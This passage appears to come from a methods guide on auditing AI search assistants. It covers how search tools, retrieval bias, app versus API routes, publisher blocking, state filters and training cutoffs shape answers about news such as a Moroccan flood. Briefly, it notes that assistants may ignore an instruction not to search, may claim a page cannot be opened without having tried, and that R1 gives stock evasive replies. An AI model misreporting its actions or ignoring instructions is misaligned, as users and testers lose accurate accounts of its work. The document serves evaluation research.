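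A more reliable result is that the effect of the search tool depended on the model. Switching from Tavily to Gensee raised the direct model's total by about six points but lowered the reasoning model's by about two. Jin and colleagues examined one question from a shopper who wanted a laptop that met several requirements. Tavily returned pages that focused on one requirement, and the direct model used them as they were. The reasoning model used Tavily again to search for the missing information. A capable model can therefore make up for a poor search tool, so a tester cannot measure the effect of search once and apply the result to every assistant.

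Even this pattern warrants caution. The paper reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals for the four combinations, so the two-point fall might be noise. The corresponding author works at GenseeAI, which makes the higher-scoring tool. Most importantly for factual disagreements, the experiment scored the cited pages, not the answers. A recent, neutral page from a reputable newspaper would score well even if its count of evacuees was a week out of date.

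For the flood question, a tester could use the same design but record the number in each answer. The tester asks two models the question in Arabic with each of two search tools, twice per combination, for eight answers. If both models give 50,000 with one tool and 180,000 with the other, the search tool causes the difference. If each model gives the same number with both tools, but the two models' numbers differ, the cause is the model. The models may read the pages differently or, because each writes its own queries, search for different things. The query logs help to distinguish these two causes.

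A developer can often run this test on a commercial model by turning off its built-in search and connecting another search tool. The result applies to the model with that tool, not to the product people use.

### Search engines can favour answers they already know

Changing the search tool may also introduce a second language model. Many search systems use dense retrieval, in which a model converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers. The system then ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. Because these retrieval models are trained on large amounts of text, they learn facts as well as meanings.

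In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested whether those facts affect the ranking. They took simple factual statements and wrote two passages for each, identical except that one contained the standard answer and the other a different answer of the same type. A retrieval model that ranked passages only by subject should not favor either one.

To measure what each retrieval model already knew, they used the part of it that predicts missing words, without showing it any passage:

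knowledge score = log(probability of the standard answer) − log(probability of the alternative)

If the model gives the standard answer a probability of 0.4 and the alternative 0.1, the knowledge score is log 4, or about 1.4. A score of zero means the model assigns both the same probability. The researchers then checked whether the passage containing the standard answer had a larger ranking advantage when the knowledge score was higher.

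The knowledge score correlated with the ranking advantage in all eight retrieval models tested, with 1,000 examples each. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52, so the score accounts for about 4 to 27 percent of the variation in the ranking advantage. They were weaker (0.13 to 0.30) in a harder test where the passage with the familiar answer was about the wrong relationship. On a separate set of questions with several correct answers, the models again favoured the familiar answer.

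This kind of bias could matter most for facts that change. A retrieval model whose training ended before January 2026 can't have learned the flood figures, but it may well have learned the share of merchant mariners who are Indian. If it learned the ten percent figure from English-language reports, it might rank pages with that figure above a page that gives seven percent. An assistant that reported ten percent would then seem to have followed the evidence, even though the search engine had already ranked pages with that figure higher.

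It is unknown whether this happens in ChatGPT or Gemini. Avigad and colleagues did not test any assistant's live search. They used single sentences written from templates, with answers short enough for the model to process as one unit of text, and included only examples where the model already favoured the standard answer. A commercial search engine also uses other signals, such as a site's reputation or a page's date, which could reduce the effect. Avigad and colleagues expect the bias to grow as retrieval models become more knowledgeable, but in the one pair that differed only in size, the larger model had a slightly lower correlation in the main test (0.47 against 0.52).

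Search engines can also match words too literally. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews questions about mental health. For one question about anxiety medication, the citations included Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise next to a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. A tester can easily spot an absurd citation like this, but would notice a slight preference for familiar answers only by comparing the pages a search ranked highly with those it ranked lower.

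### The app and the programming interface can use different sources

Researchers often test assistants through a programming interface (API) because it lets them choose the model, fix its settings and send thousands of questions cheaply. Most people use the app or website instead. The two can use different models, instructions and search settings, even under the same brand name.

The clearest evidence for news comes from *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research. It compared the sources that ChatGPT gave for news questions on its website and through the API. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers analysed more than 24,000 answers from German-speaking countries over five weeks. *Welt* and *Bild*, both owned by the publisher Axel Springer,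 made up about 13 percent of references on the website but only 2 percent through the API. *Welt* was the most cited source on the website and ranked 61st through the API.

Public broadcasters' share also differed, at 34.6 percent of sources on the website and 12.2 percent through the API. Encyclopedias such as Wikipedia accounted for almost 15 percent of the API's sources. Axel Springer's licensing agreement with OpenAI may partly explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish that, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI does not explain it. Someone who had studied ChatGPT only through the API would have concluded that *Welt* and *Bild* were minor sources for its German readers.

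Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran a more tightly matched test in September 2026. As soon as the ChatGPT or Gemini app had answered one of their 117 product questions, they sent the same question to that company's API, typically within a fifth of a second. They also repeated every question, which shows how much the app's and the API's answers each vary when the question stays the same.

| Average overlap of cited websites | ChatGPT | Gemini |
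|---|---|---|
| App, same question twice | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| API, same question twice | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| App and API | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The localization index can also compare the two routes, app and API, instead of two locations. Averaging the two baselines and subtracting the overlap between app and API gives 0.20 for ChatGPT and 0.22 for Gemini. In Chen and Koudas's audit, which used similar questions but a different Gemini model, changing the country gave an index of 0.23 for Gemini's sources on non-local questions. The choice of route may therefore matter about as much as the user's country. Changes in the news or the search index can't explain why the two routes overlapped less than the repeats did, because the app and API requests were almost simultaneous, while the repeats were roughly two hours apart.

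ChatGPT's API also cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while its app cited more technology reviewers. This could easily change a fact in the answer, since a manufacturer and an independent reviewer may give different battery lives for the same laptop.

The researchers acknowledge that these differences don't isolate the effect of using the app instead of the API. They chose API models to match the apps as closely as they could, but the ChatGPT app doesn't show logged-out users which model it is running. When asked, the app named the same model they were using through the API, but they couldn't verify this. Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation.

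Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem in July 2026, when they followed their study of the free consumer products with a parallel one through the three developers' APIs. None of the developers discloses which model version runs its free product, so the researchers chose a plausible stand-in for each and call the comparison suggestive. They also note that an app shows its sources as links, while an API returns them as data in a format that varies by company. A tester therefore has to decide what counts as a source before comparing the two.

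A study that uses only the API should therefore limit its conclusions to the API. This applies to Chen and Koudas's location results too. The API is still the better place to look for causes, since a tester can hold the model constant there and see which pages the search returned. To find out whether the results carry over to the app, the tester can ask the app a sample of the same questions on the same day, twice each, and compare the sources and the facts. The timing matters because, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns, companies often update their models without announcing it, so a model with the same name may behave differently a month later.

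Suppose a reader sends in a screenshot of the ChatGPT app answering the flood question with 50,000, but a tester who asks through the API gets 180,000 every time. The app's search may have returned different reports, in which case the reader's answer was not a chance error. The tester would have to repeat the question in the app to find out.

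## Checking which sources the search could find and open

GPT-5 cited the Ukrainian news agency UNN and the website Maghrebi.org for its figure of 50,000 evacuees. It did not cite BBC Arabic, perhaps because the search engine had not stored the article or had ranked it too low, or because the BBC had barred OpenAI from reading it. A tester can often find out which, but only by looking for the missing article as well as checking the pages the assistant cited.

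### What went wrong in the news audit

Suzgun and colleagues based their questions on articles from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each service has its own journalists, so its articles are not translations of an English original. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per service from that day's articles. Each question was about a specific detail, such as a figure or a name, and had five options. The six assistants answered all 2,100 questions with web search on, for a total of 12,600 answers.

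| Assistant | Correct, all services | Correct, Hindi | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | 0.0% |

Across the assistants, accuracy averaged 79.3 percent for Hindi and between 88.9 and 91.3 percent for the other five services. Every assistant did worst in Hindi. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within 2.4 points of English, so a general weakness outside English can't explain the Hindi result. The researchers suspect that search engines index pages in the Hindi script poorly, or that they don't handle the different spellings of Hindi names well.

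Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi ran more local, transport and education stories, and the assistants did worse on those topics in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. Sending every request from the United States may also have widened the gap, particularly for the Gemini models, because in Chen and Koudas's audit Gemini's sources changed with the country of the network.

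The scores are also higher than they would be for ordinary questions. When the researchers removed the answer options on one day in April, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points overall and by 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic.

Retrieval failure, where the search returned little or nothing relevant, was the largest of the audit's eight error categories, at 38.8 percent of errors. Source divergence, where the assistant used a relevant page whose details differed from the BBC's, accounted for another 32.7 percent. The assistant had the right source and misread it in only 3.3 percent of errors. The mix varied by language. Retrieval failure made up almost half of the Russian errors, and source divergence made up about 39 percent of the errors in both Hindi and French.

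Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't separate the search engine's part in the errors from the model's, so their results don't show that the search engine caused 71.5 percent of the errors.

"Wrong" here also means different from the BBC article, so an answer marked wrong may still be true. One French question asked how much land Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida, administered there from 1813. BBC Afrique gave about two hectares, or five acres. Grok, citing Wikipedia and the US National Park Service, among others, described a grant of five acres and a later one of 350 acres in the same year. It answered with the larger grant, and the audit marked it wrong. A tester comparing two assistants should record this as a disagreement about which grant the question meant.

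### Working through the merchant-mariner question

The merchant-mariner error shows that a citation can leave much about an answer unexplained. GPT-5 answered ten percent in a single sentence with a link to sagarsandesh.in, while BBC Hindi's figure was seven percent. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes the linked source as an English-language industry portal that gave the widely circulated range of 10 to 12 percent.

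Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the search ranked the English source above the Hindi article. That is plausible, but their appendix lists several reasons why Hindi questions in general could lead to English pages. Most pages on a topic may be in English, the search engine may favour English pages, the model may phrase its queries in a way that finds them, or the model's training on mostly English text may bias its choices. The researchers could not separate these causes because the companies do not let outsiders see how their search systems work.

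The query log would narrow down the possible causes. If GPT-5 searched in English, the wording of its query led to the English page. If it searched in Hindi and got only English pages back, the index or the ranking is the likelier cause. If the BBC Hindi article was among the results and GPT-5 cited the portal anyway, the model skipped the article or could not open it.

The audit's explanation of the Hindi errors gives too little weight to blocking. GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2 percent of its answers across all six services, so it may have had no access to the BBC Hindi article even if the search engine handled Hindi well. To test the language explanation, a tester would need a Hindi page that contains the seven percent figure and whose publisher allows OpenAI to read it.

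The wider evidence for a bias towards English is also unclear. English Wikipedia was the most cited website for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, but it accounted for only 3.1 percent of citations. Dozens of Hindi outlets with a fraction of a percent each could together account for more. The total share of citations in each language would be more informative than a ranking of individual websites.

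Even that total depends on how a study determines a page's language. Suzgun and colleagues gave each website one main language. Nguyen and colleagues looked at individual links and found that results varied greatly with the method. In June and July 2026 they put three mental health questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in seven languages, asking each question ten times per product and language. For questions in Twi, a language of Ghana, only 2.5 percent of citations went to websites with a matching national domain. The share rose to 37.6 percent when they also counted pages whose address indicated the right language. For Spanish it rose from 11.3 to 46.2 percent, largely because the assistants cited Spanish-language pages on US government websites.

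The language of the question also affected how many sources there were to check, if any. English answers to these three questions cited 12.3 sources on average, and answers in the other languages cited 9.2. ChatGPT gave no sources in 33 percent of its Twi answers and 23 percent of its Japanese ones, and AI Overviews gave none for 30 percent of the Hindi questions. Perplexity's count barely changed between languages. These results come from only three questions, and the exact rates could easily differ for news, but a tester working in several languages should report the share of answers without sources separately.

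### Publishers that block assistants or sell them access

A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt on its website, but crawlers can ignore it. A paywall withholds the text from visitors without a subscription. Under a licensing deal, an AI company typically gets the articles directly from the publisher, so it doesn't need to crawl the site.

The BBC uses robots.txt to keep out AI companies and has threatened legal action against Perplexity. Suzgun and colleagues think this accounts for much of the difference in how often the assistants cited it. Grok cited the BBC most, despite having no publicly known agreement with it. The researchers suggest that xAI may crawl more freely than its competitors. They cite a report by the security company DataDome in which one request for Grok to open a page led to 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none of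 which identified itself as xAI. The report is consistent with their suggestion but doesn't show how Grok obtained BBC articles.

British data are stronger evidence that blocking matters. For *Revealed* (2026), the think tank Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) ran 100 news queries through four AI tools in late 2025 and examined more than 2,500 links.

| Tool | Answers using the BBC | Answers using the Guardian |
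|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini | 0% | 53% |
| Perplexity | 36% | not reported |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | not reported |

The contrast between Google's two products is the most revealing. The BBC was absent from Gemini but was the top source in AI Overviews. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) explains that publishers could at that time opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but could not do the same for AI Overviews. This suggests that the BBC was missing from Gemini because it had opted out. OpenAI also attributes the BBC's absence from ChatGPT to the publisher's choice. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, the company says it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News not to allow their content in ChatGPT's answers.

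The audit did find a few BBC citations in Gemini's answers. It accessed Gemini through the programming interface from the United States and asked about BBC stories, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The audit may also have undercounted BBC citations, because Gemini's interface returns redirect links that hide the final address from automated analysis.

It is harder to show that licensing deals raise a publisher's share. The Guardian has a deal with OpenAI and was ChatGPT's top source, but that deal can't explain why Gemini used it almost as often. IPPR treats the influence of such payments as an open question. It seems clear that a few outlets dominate. Tobitt reports that, on average, 34 percent of each tool's links to journalism went to a single brand. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, Nielsen (2026) applied a standard measure of market concentration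 to IPPR's data and concluded that AI tools concentrate attention on fewer outlets than other ways of finding news do.

A deal doesn't guarantee that an assistant can find an article either. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked them to identify each article. Google returned the source of every excerpt within its first three results. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's crawler and was part of a content partnership with the company, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten articles.

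Blocking a chatbot's crawler did not always keep a publisher's reporting out of its answers either. Perplexity Pro correctly identified almost a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, yet ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. The test ran each query only once, on tools that are now long out of date, so its error rates no longer mean much. But other websites still republish articles, so a tester should not assume that an assistant has no access to reporting from a publisher that blocks it.

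Blocking alone does not explain a wrong answer, because assistants that almost never cited the BBC still found most of the facts on other pages. To blame blocking for the 50,000 figure, a tester would have to show that the 180,000 figure was hard to find elsewhere.

### Laws and state filters

Governments can also get pages removed from search results, often only in some countries. In March 2022, the Council of the European Union adopted Regulation 2022/350, which prohibits operators from broadcasting content by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik or helping others to do so. The text mentions internet providers and video platforms but not search engines, yet the European Commission told Google that the ban covers search results for users in the EU. The Council later added more outlets, including RT's Arabic service.

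This could change the answer to a question like the one about the flood. RT Arabic was among the websites GPT-4o mini cited most for the audit's Arabic questions, and those requests came from the United States, where the EU ban doesn't apply. The same request from Berlin might return different pages, but a tester can't tell from the regulation alone whether a particular assistant complies with it.

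Delisting removes a page from the results of searches for a person's name, but the page stays online and other searches can still find it. People in the EU can ask a search engine to delist certain results for their own name. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not require Google to remove such results worldwide. Google must remove them from its versions for all member states and, if necessary, discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions. Because an assistant writes its own queries, it could miss a delisted page by adding a name the user left out, or find one by dropping a name the user included.

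Chinese and Russian search engines filter results on political grounds. In *Missing Links* (2023), Knockel, Kato and Dirks of the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto identified more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight search platforms available in China. Baidu had more rules than the Chinese version of Microsoft's Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. In September 2021, a Russian court ordered Google and Yandex to stop showing results for "Smart Voting", an opposition campaign. Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022) found that neither fully complied, but Yandex removed links to the opposition's own websites while Google kept ranking them highly.

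Those studies measured search engines. An assistant would have the same gaps only if it used a filtered version of one of those engines. For example, the findings about Bing in China don't show that Microsoft filters the results it supplies to assistants in Canada.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, has tested assistants directly, but its tests don't isolate search. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools with ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. If each tool answered once per claim in each language, the gap is about ten answers out of 110, so chance could account for much of it.

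In a second audit a few weeks later, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots failed mainly because they often declined to answer. A refusal could come from the model's training or from a filter in the product, even if the search returned every relevant page. A tester should therefore record refusals separately from missing sources.

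### Topics with few reliable pages

Sometimes the search works and no publisher has blocked anything, but hardly any reliable pages exist. Researchers call such a topic a data void. Anyone who publishes on it first, or most often, can supply most of what a search returns. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes false claims that Ukraine's president had bought luxury properties with stolen aid. The claims used rare names, such as the "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus, that few other pages would have mentioned together with the president. When NewsGuard tested ten leading models on these stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

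In a larger test in the summer of 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025 (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR and NewsGuard put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026).

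On average, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time, and they left false narratives unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, but they varied widely by company. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's debunked fewer than half of theirs.

NPR also found that the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned websites roughly as often as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage probably didn't come from avoiding those sites. The chatbots may have found better pages as well, or the models may have identified the claims as doubtful. Telling these explanations apart would require the full search results.

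The comparison also judged chatbots and search engines by different standards. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the narrative at all, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page offered false information. Google objected that many "failed" answers gave useful context and that the questions were not typical of what people ask. All the questions were in English. The companies have since changed some of the responses, so nobody can now repeat the test exactly.

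The chatbots' success seems at odds with another part of the February news audit, in which Suzgun and colleagues slipped a small falsehood into questions about real events. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the false premise 20 percent of the time and GPT-5 accepted it 64 percent of the time. NPR probably tested newer assistants, but data voids may also help explain the difference. Fact-checkers had already written about the propaganda narratives, so a search could find a page that contradicted them, whereas nobody had published a correction of a detail the researchers had just invented.

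Researchers disagree about why assistants cite Kremlin-linked sites. One explanation is that Russia floods the web with articles so that AI systems will absorb them, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Another is that assistants cite these sites only when they find little else, a situation known as a data void. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested both explanations in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent cited Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. The researchers concluded that data voids explained the citations better than grooming did.

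The study was small. The two explanations are also compatible, since a propagandist could deliberately choose a topic nobody else has written about. An assistant that cites these sites even on topics with plenty of reliable coverage would be evidence of grooming. A tester can check for this by pairing each question about an obscure claim with one about a widely reported event. If the Kremlin-linked sites appear only for the obscure claims, a data void better explains how they got into the answers, whatever their publishers intended.

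### Logging missing and unreadable sources

Before asking the assistant anything, the tester should collect pages that answer the question. For the flood, these might include the BBC Arabic article, a report from a Moroccan news agency and some early English reports. The tester saves a copy of each page and records its address, language, publication date and the number of evacuees it reports. It helps to know at this stage whether only one outlet ever published the 180,000 figure.

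The tester then asks the question twice from each location and saves the queries, the full list of results, any pages the assistant opened and any error messages. They need to open Gemini's redirect links in a browser straight away so that the log contains the real addresses. They also log answers with no sources, because leaving them out would make the search look more reliable than it was.

Next, the tester looks for each page from the original list. If a page isn't among the results, the tester asks the assistant to search for its exact headline, and enters the same headline into an ordinary search engine from the same location. The tester also asks the assistant to open the page's address directly. The requests can have these outcomes:

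| What the tester sees | What to record |
|---|---|
| The page doesn't appear even for its exact headline | Not found: missing from the index, blocked or removed |
| The headline finds it, but the assistant's own queries did not | Missed: the query or the ranking |
| It was in the results, but the assistant neither opened nor cited it | Passed over: the model's choice |
| The assistant tried to open it and got an error or only the first lines | Unreadable: a block, a paywall or a technical fault |
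| Another website's copy appears | Reached through a copy |
| The page did not exist when the assistant answered | Not yet published |

If a search for a page's headline finds the page in Toronto but not in Berlin, a legal restriction may be the cause, though ordinary differences in ranking could have the same effect. The tester can repeat both searches to check for noise, then look for a legal notice on the results page or an order that names the publisher.

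When the assistant can't open a page, the tester saves the publisher's robots.txt file the same day and checks it for the name of the assistant's crawler. OpenAI's search crawler is called OAI-SearchBot, and publishers use the name Google-Extended to opt out of Gemini. Not every company had disclosed its crawler's name when the Tow Center ran its test. A blocking service such as Cloudflare's may also turn away a crawler that the file allows. The file therefore shows what the publisher asked for, but the error message is better evidence of what happened. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence than either, since a model may report that a page can't be opened without having tried to open it.

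Suppose ChatGPT finds the BBC Arabic article by its headline but can't open it, while it can open the Moroccan agency's report, which also gives 180,000. Blocking then explains why ChatGPT didn't cite the BBC, but not why it answered 50,000. The tester would have to go back to the queries and check whether any of them returned the agency's report.

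## Asking the same questions with search turned off

GPT-5 cited a page that put the Indian share of merchant mariners at ten percent or more, but it may have learned the figure in training and then found a page that agreed. To check, a tester asks the question again in the search-off condition, where the model answers without any search tool or supplied documents. If GPT-5 still answers ten percent, it can produce the figure without the page. If it gives another figure or none, its earlier answer probably depended on the page.

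### Ways to turn search off

The cleanest way to test a commercial model is to call its API without the search tool. The model then can't search, but the provider may still add hidden instructions or filter the answer.

Leaving out OpenAI's search tool may also remove the assumption davidg707 noticed, that the user is in the United States. A tester can keep the location constant by stating it in the question, both with search and without. The search models in OpenAI's older interface don't let the tester turn search off, so the tester would have to change the model as well as the search setting.

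In an app, the tester can turn search off if there is a setting for it, as there is for Claude, or tell the assistant not to search. An instruction is less reliable because the model may ignore it, and the extra words may change the answer. With either method, the app's own instructions stay in place. Claude's, which Suzgun and colleagues quote, tell the model to point the user to web search when it isn't certain, so Claude may hedge more in the app than through the API.

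Some companies also let people download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A tester who runs the weights on their own computer avoids the provider's hidden instructions, location lookup and filters, though anything the company trained into the model remains. This isn't possible for GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, whose weights are not public.

| Method | Can the model search? | What stays in place |
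|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool out of an API request | No | Any hidden instructions and filters from the provider |
| Tell the app not to search | Yes, if it ignores the instruction | The app's instructions, location, memory and filters |
| Run the weights locally | No | Instructions that the tester or the local software adds |

Testers can use the flood question to check whether each of the three methods has turned search off. If a model trained before the flood answers 180,000 without seeing any answer options, it is probably still searching. For a newer model, testers can use a question about a story from the past week.

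### Recent news measures dependence on search

Suzgun and colleagues repeated the US and Canada questions from their news audit with search disabled. The assistants answered 51 to 61 percent correctly, compared with 89 to 97 percent with search. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, by 46 points, as its wrong answers rose from 0.8 to 12.2 of the 25 daily questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell the least, by 31 points. The ranges evidently leave out GPT-4o mini, which scored 74.3 percent with search. It may have been left out because the audit used one of OpenAI's search models for it.

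It may seem odd that models could answer more than half of the questions about events after their training. One reason is that random guessing among the five options would get 20 percent right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. For the average search-off score of about 57 percent:

k + 0.2 × (1 − k) = 0.57, so k ≈ 0.46

Even 46 percent is probably too high, because a model can often rule out an implausible option without knowing the answer. But some questions in the audit were about old facts that a model could have learned years earlier. One, from a story about a murder-for-hire case, asked which Indian government department houses the country's foreign intelligence service.

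The drop of 31 to 46 points measures how much the assistants depended on search for these questions, not their dispositions. If no model could have learned a fact in training, two models that give different answers about it without search are mostly guessing differently. The test may show which model guesses more often, but not what either tends to assert or leave out about subjects covered in its training.

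The search-off scores help to explain the audit's weak results in Hindi. With search turned off, GPT-5's score fell from 75.4 percent to about 60 in Hindi, and from 88.6 percent to about 58 in English. GPT-5 was therefore about 13 points worse in Hindi than in English with search, but no worse without it. This is consistent with a problem in finding Hindi sources rather than in understanding Hindi, but it is only suggestive because the Hindi options may have been easier to guess.

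### Why a test of disposition needs older claims

To compare dispositions, a tester needs claims that every model had a chance to learn, so the claims must be older than the earliest training cutoff in the group. Among the audit's six assistants, the earliest cutoff was GPT-4o mini's, in October 2023, more than a year before those of the Gemini models and Claude. A question about an event in mid-2024 would have tested whether GPT-4o mini knew about the event, while testing the other models' dispositions.

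The tester should use the cutoff in the developer's technical documentation, because the system prompt may give a different one. In the audit, Claude's system prompt gave August 2025, but the model's documented training cutoff was January 2025. A margin of several months is also sensible, since a model may have seen few pages about events just before its cutoff.

The claim should be stable too. India's share of merchant mariners changes over time, so a question about it should name a year. Open questions are better than multiple choice because they remove the benefit of guessing.

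Two models may have learned different things even about an old claim. If one model omits an event, the tester can ask about it another way, such as by asking what happened in that city on that date. If the model then describes the event correctly, it had learned about the event but left it out of its first answer. If it still can't describe the event, it may not have learned about it.

### Regional assumptions without search

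Answers can still differ by region without a search. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested four models from US companies and three from Chinese companies. They gave each model 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", none of which named a country. They sent each prompt in English and in Chinese, then recorded which country's rules each answer was based on.

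| Models and language of the prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Several countries or none in particular |
|---|---|---|---|
| US models, English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 69.6% |
| US models, Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 56.3% |
| Chinese models, English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 74.4% |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

These figures are for prompts with no added instructions. The few remaining answers assumed some other country. The language of the prompt mattered more than where the company was based. When told to give one direct answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5 percent of their English answers and Chinese rules in 53.3 percent of their Chinese answers. All seven models shifted in the same direction with the language, whatever the instructions.

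Search is very unlikely to explain why the models assumed different countries' rules in different languages. The paper describes no search tool, and three of the models ran on the researchers' own systems, where a model can't reach the web unless someone connects it. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, assumed US rules in 49 percent of its English answers and 2 percent of its Chinese ones. Another, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, assumed Chinese rules in 68 percent of its Chinese answers and 3 percent of its English ones. The other four models ran through APIs, and the paper doesn't state that search was off for them. Their providers may also have added hidden instructions.

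The researchers collected only one answer per prompt in each setting, so they could not measure how much answers vary between repeat runs. But they set the models to vary their wording very little, and chance would be unlikely to shift all seven in the same direction. A bigger limitation is that the prompts were bare phrases. People who ask about unemployment benefits often mention where they live or work, and the assumption would then matter less.

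Wang and Suresh varied the language but not the user's location. Their results suggest that someone in Toronto may get Chinese rules when asking in Chinese and American rules when asking in English. Both answers could be accurate for those countries but useless to someone in Canada. A tester might mistake the difference for a disagreement about facts.

The same assumption could affect an assistant with search on. A model that treats a question in Chinese as a question about China may search for Chinese rules and cite Chinese government pages. Someone who compared only the citations would then wrongly attribute the difference to the search engine instead of the model's assumption.

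### Refusals in downloadable models

A model may also refuse certain questions because of its training. To study R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts for *R1dacted* on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, keeping only those that R1 would not answer properly and that three American models did not reject as unsafe. R1 gave a stock reply positive about China in 97.3 percent of cases and openly refused in the rest. They report this behaviour in the downloadable model as well as in DeepSeek's chatbot, so a filter on the website can't be the whole cause.

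They also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 refused or gave a stock reply to every question on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward.

When the researchers translated the original English prompts, R1 avoided answering 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. The English rate was 100 percent because the researchers had selected only prompts that R1 avoided answering in English. Even with search turned off, a tester who asked R1 about Taiwan in English and in Farsi could easily get a stock reply to one and a real answer to the other.

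Missing knowledge doesn't explain most of these replies. R1 summarized and translated articles on the same subjects without any sign of censorship, and the researchers could get it to answer almost 98 percent of the original prompts in full, though some of those answers may have been inaccurate.

The result does not hold for all of DeepSeek's models, let alone all Chinese models. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 avoided 13.4 percent of the same prompts, and six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output avoided at most 0.3 percent. The full R1 is far too large for an ordinary computer, so a tester might run one of the smaller models instead and wrongly conclude that R1 answers freely.

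Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran the downloadable model, but the official web version was much stricter. The difference must come from something the company added around the model, though the researchers couldn't see what. These rates may not apply to the models DeepSeek has released since.

### Whether assistants find answers or confirm them

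Even when an assistant searches, its answer may come largely from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this using BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 percent of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 20.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With search, the two models scored 73.0 and 69.8 percent. These similar scores don't show that the models are equally good at searching, because MiniMax M2.5 could already answer many more of the questions without it.

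The researchers then let six models search a fixed collection from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. The models averaged 6.2 percent, compared with 26.1 percent with no search at all. One possible reason is that more than half of the queries in the search logs relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in search results. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models for which the paper gives figures used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time. The researchers conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses.

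The experiment with missing documents is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the collection still contained documents chosen because they were misleading, and these could draw a model away from a correct answer. A model that finds no support and declines to answer also scores zero, although declining may be sensible. Starting from a guess isn't a fault in itself, since good human researchers do it too. The low use of supporting evidence is more worrying, because it means a model can have the right page and still give its own answer.

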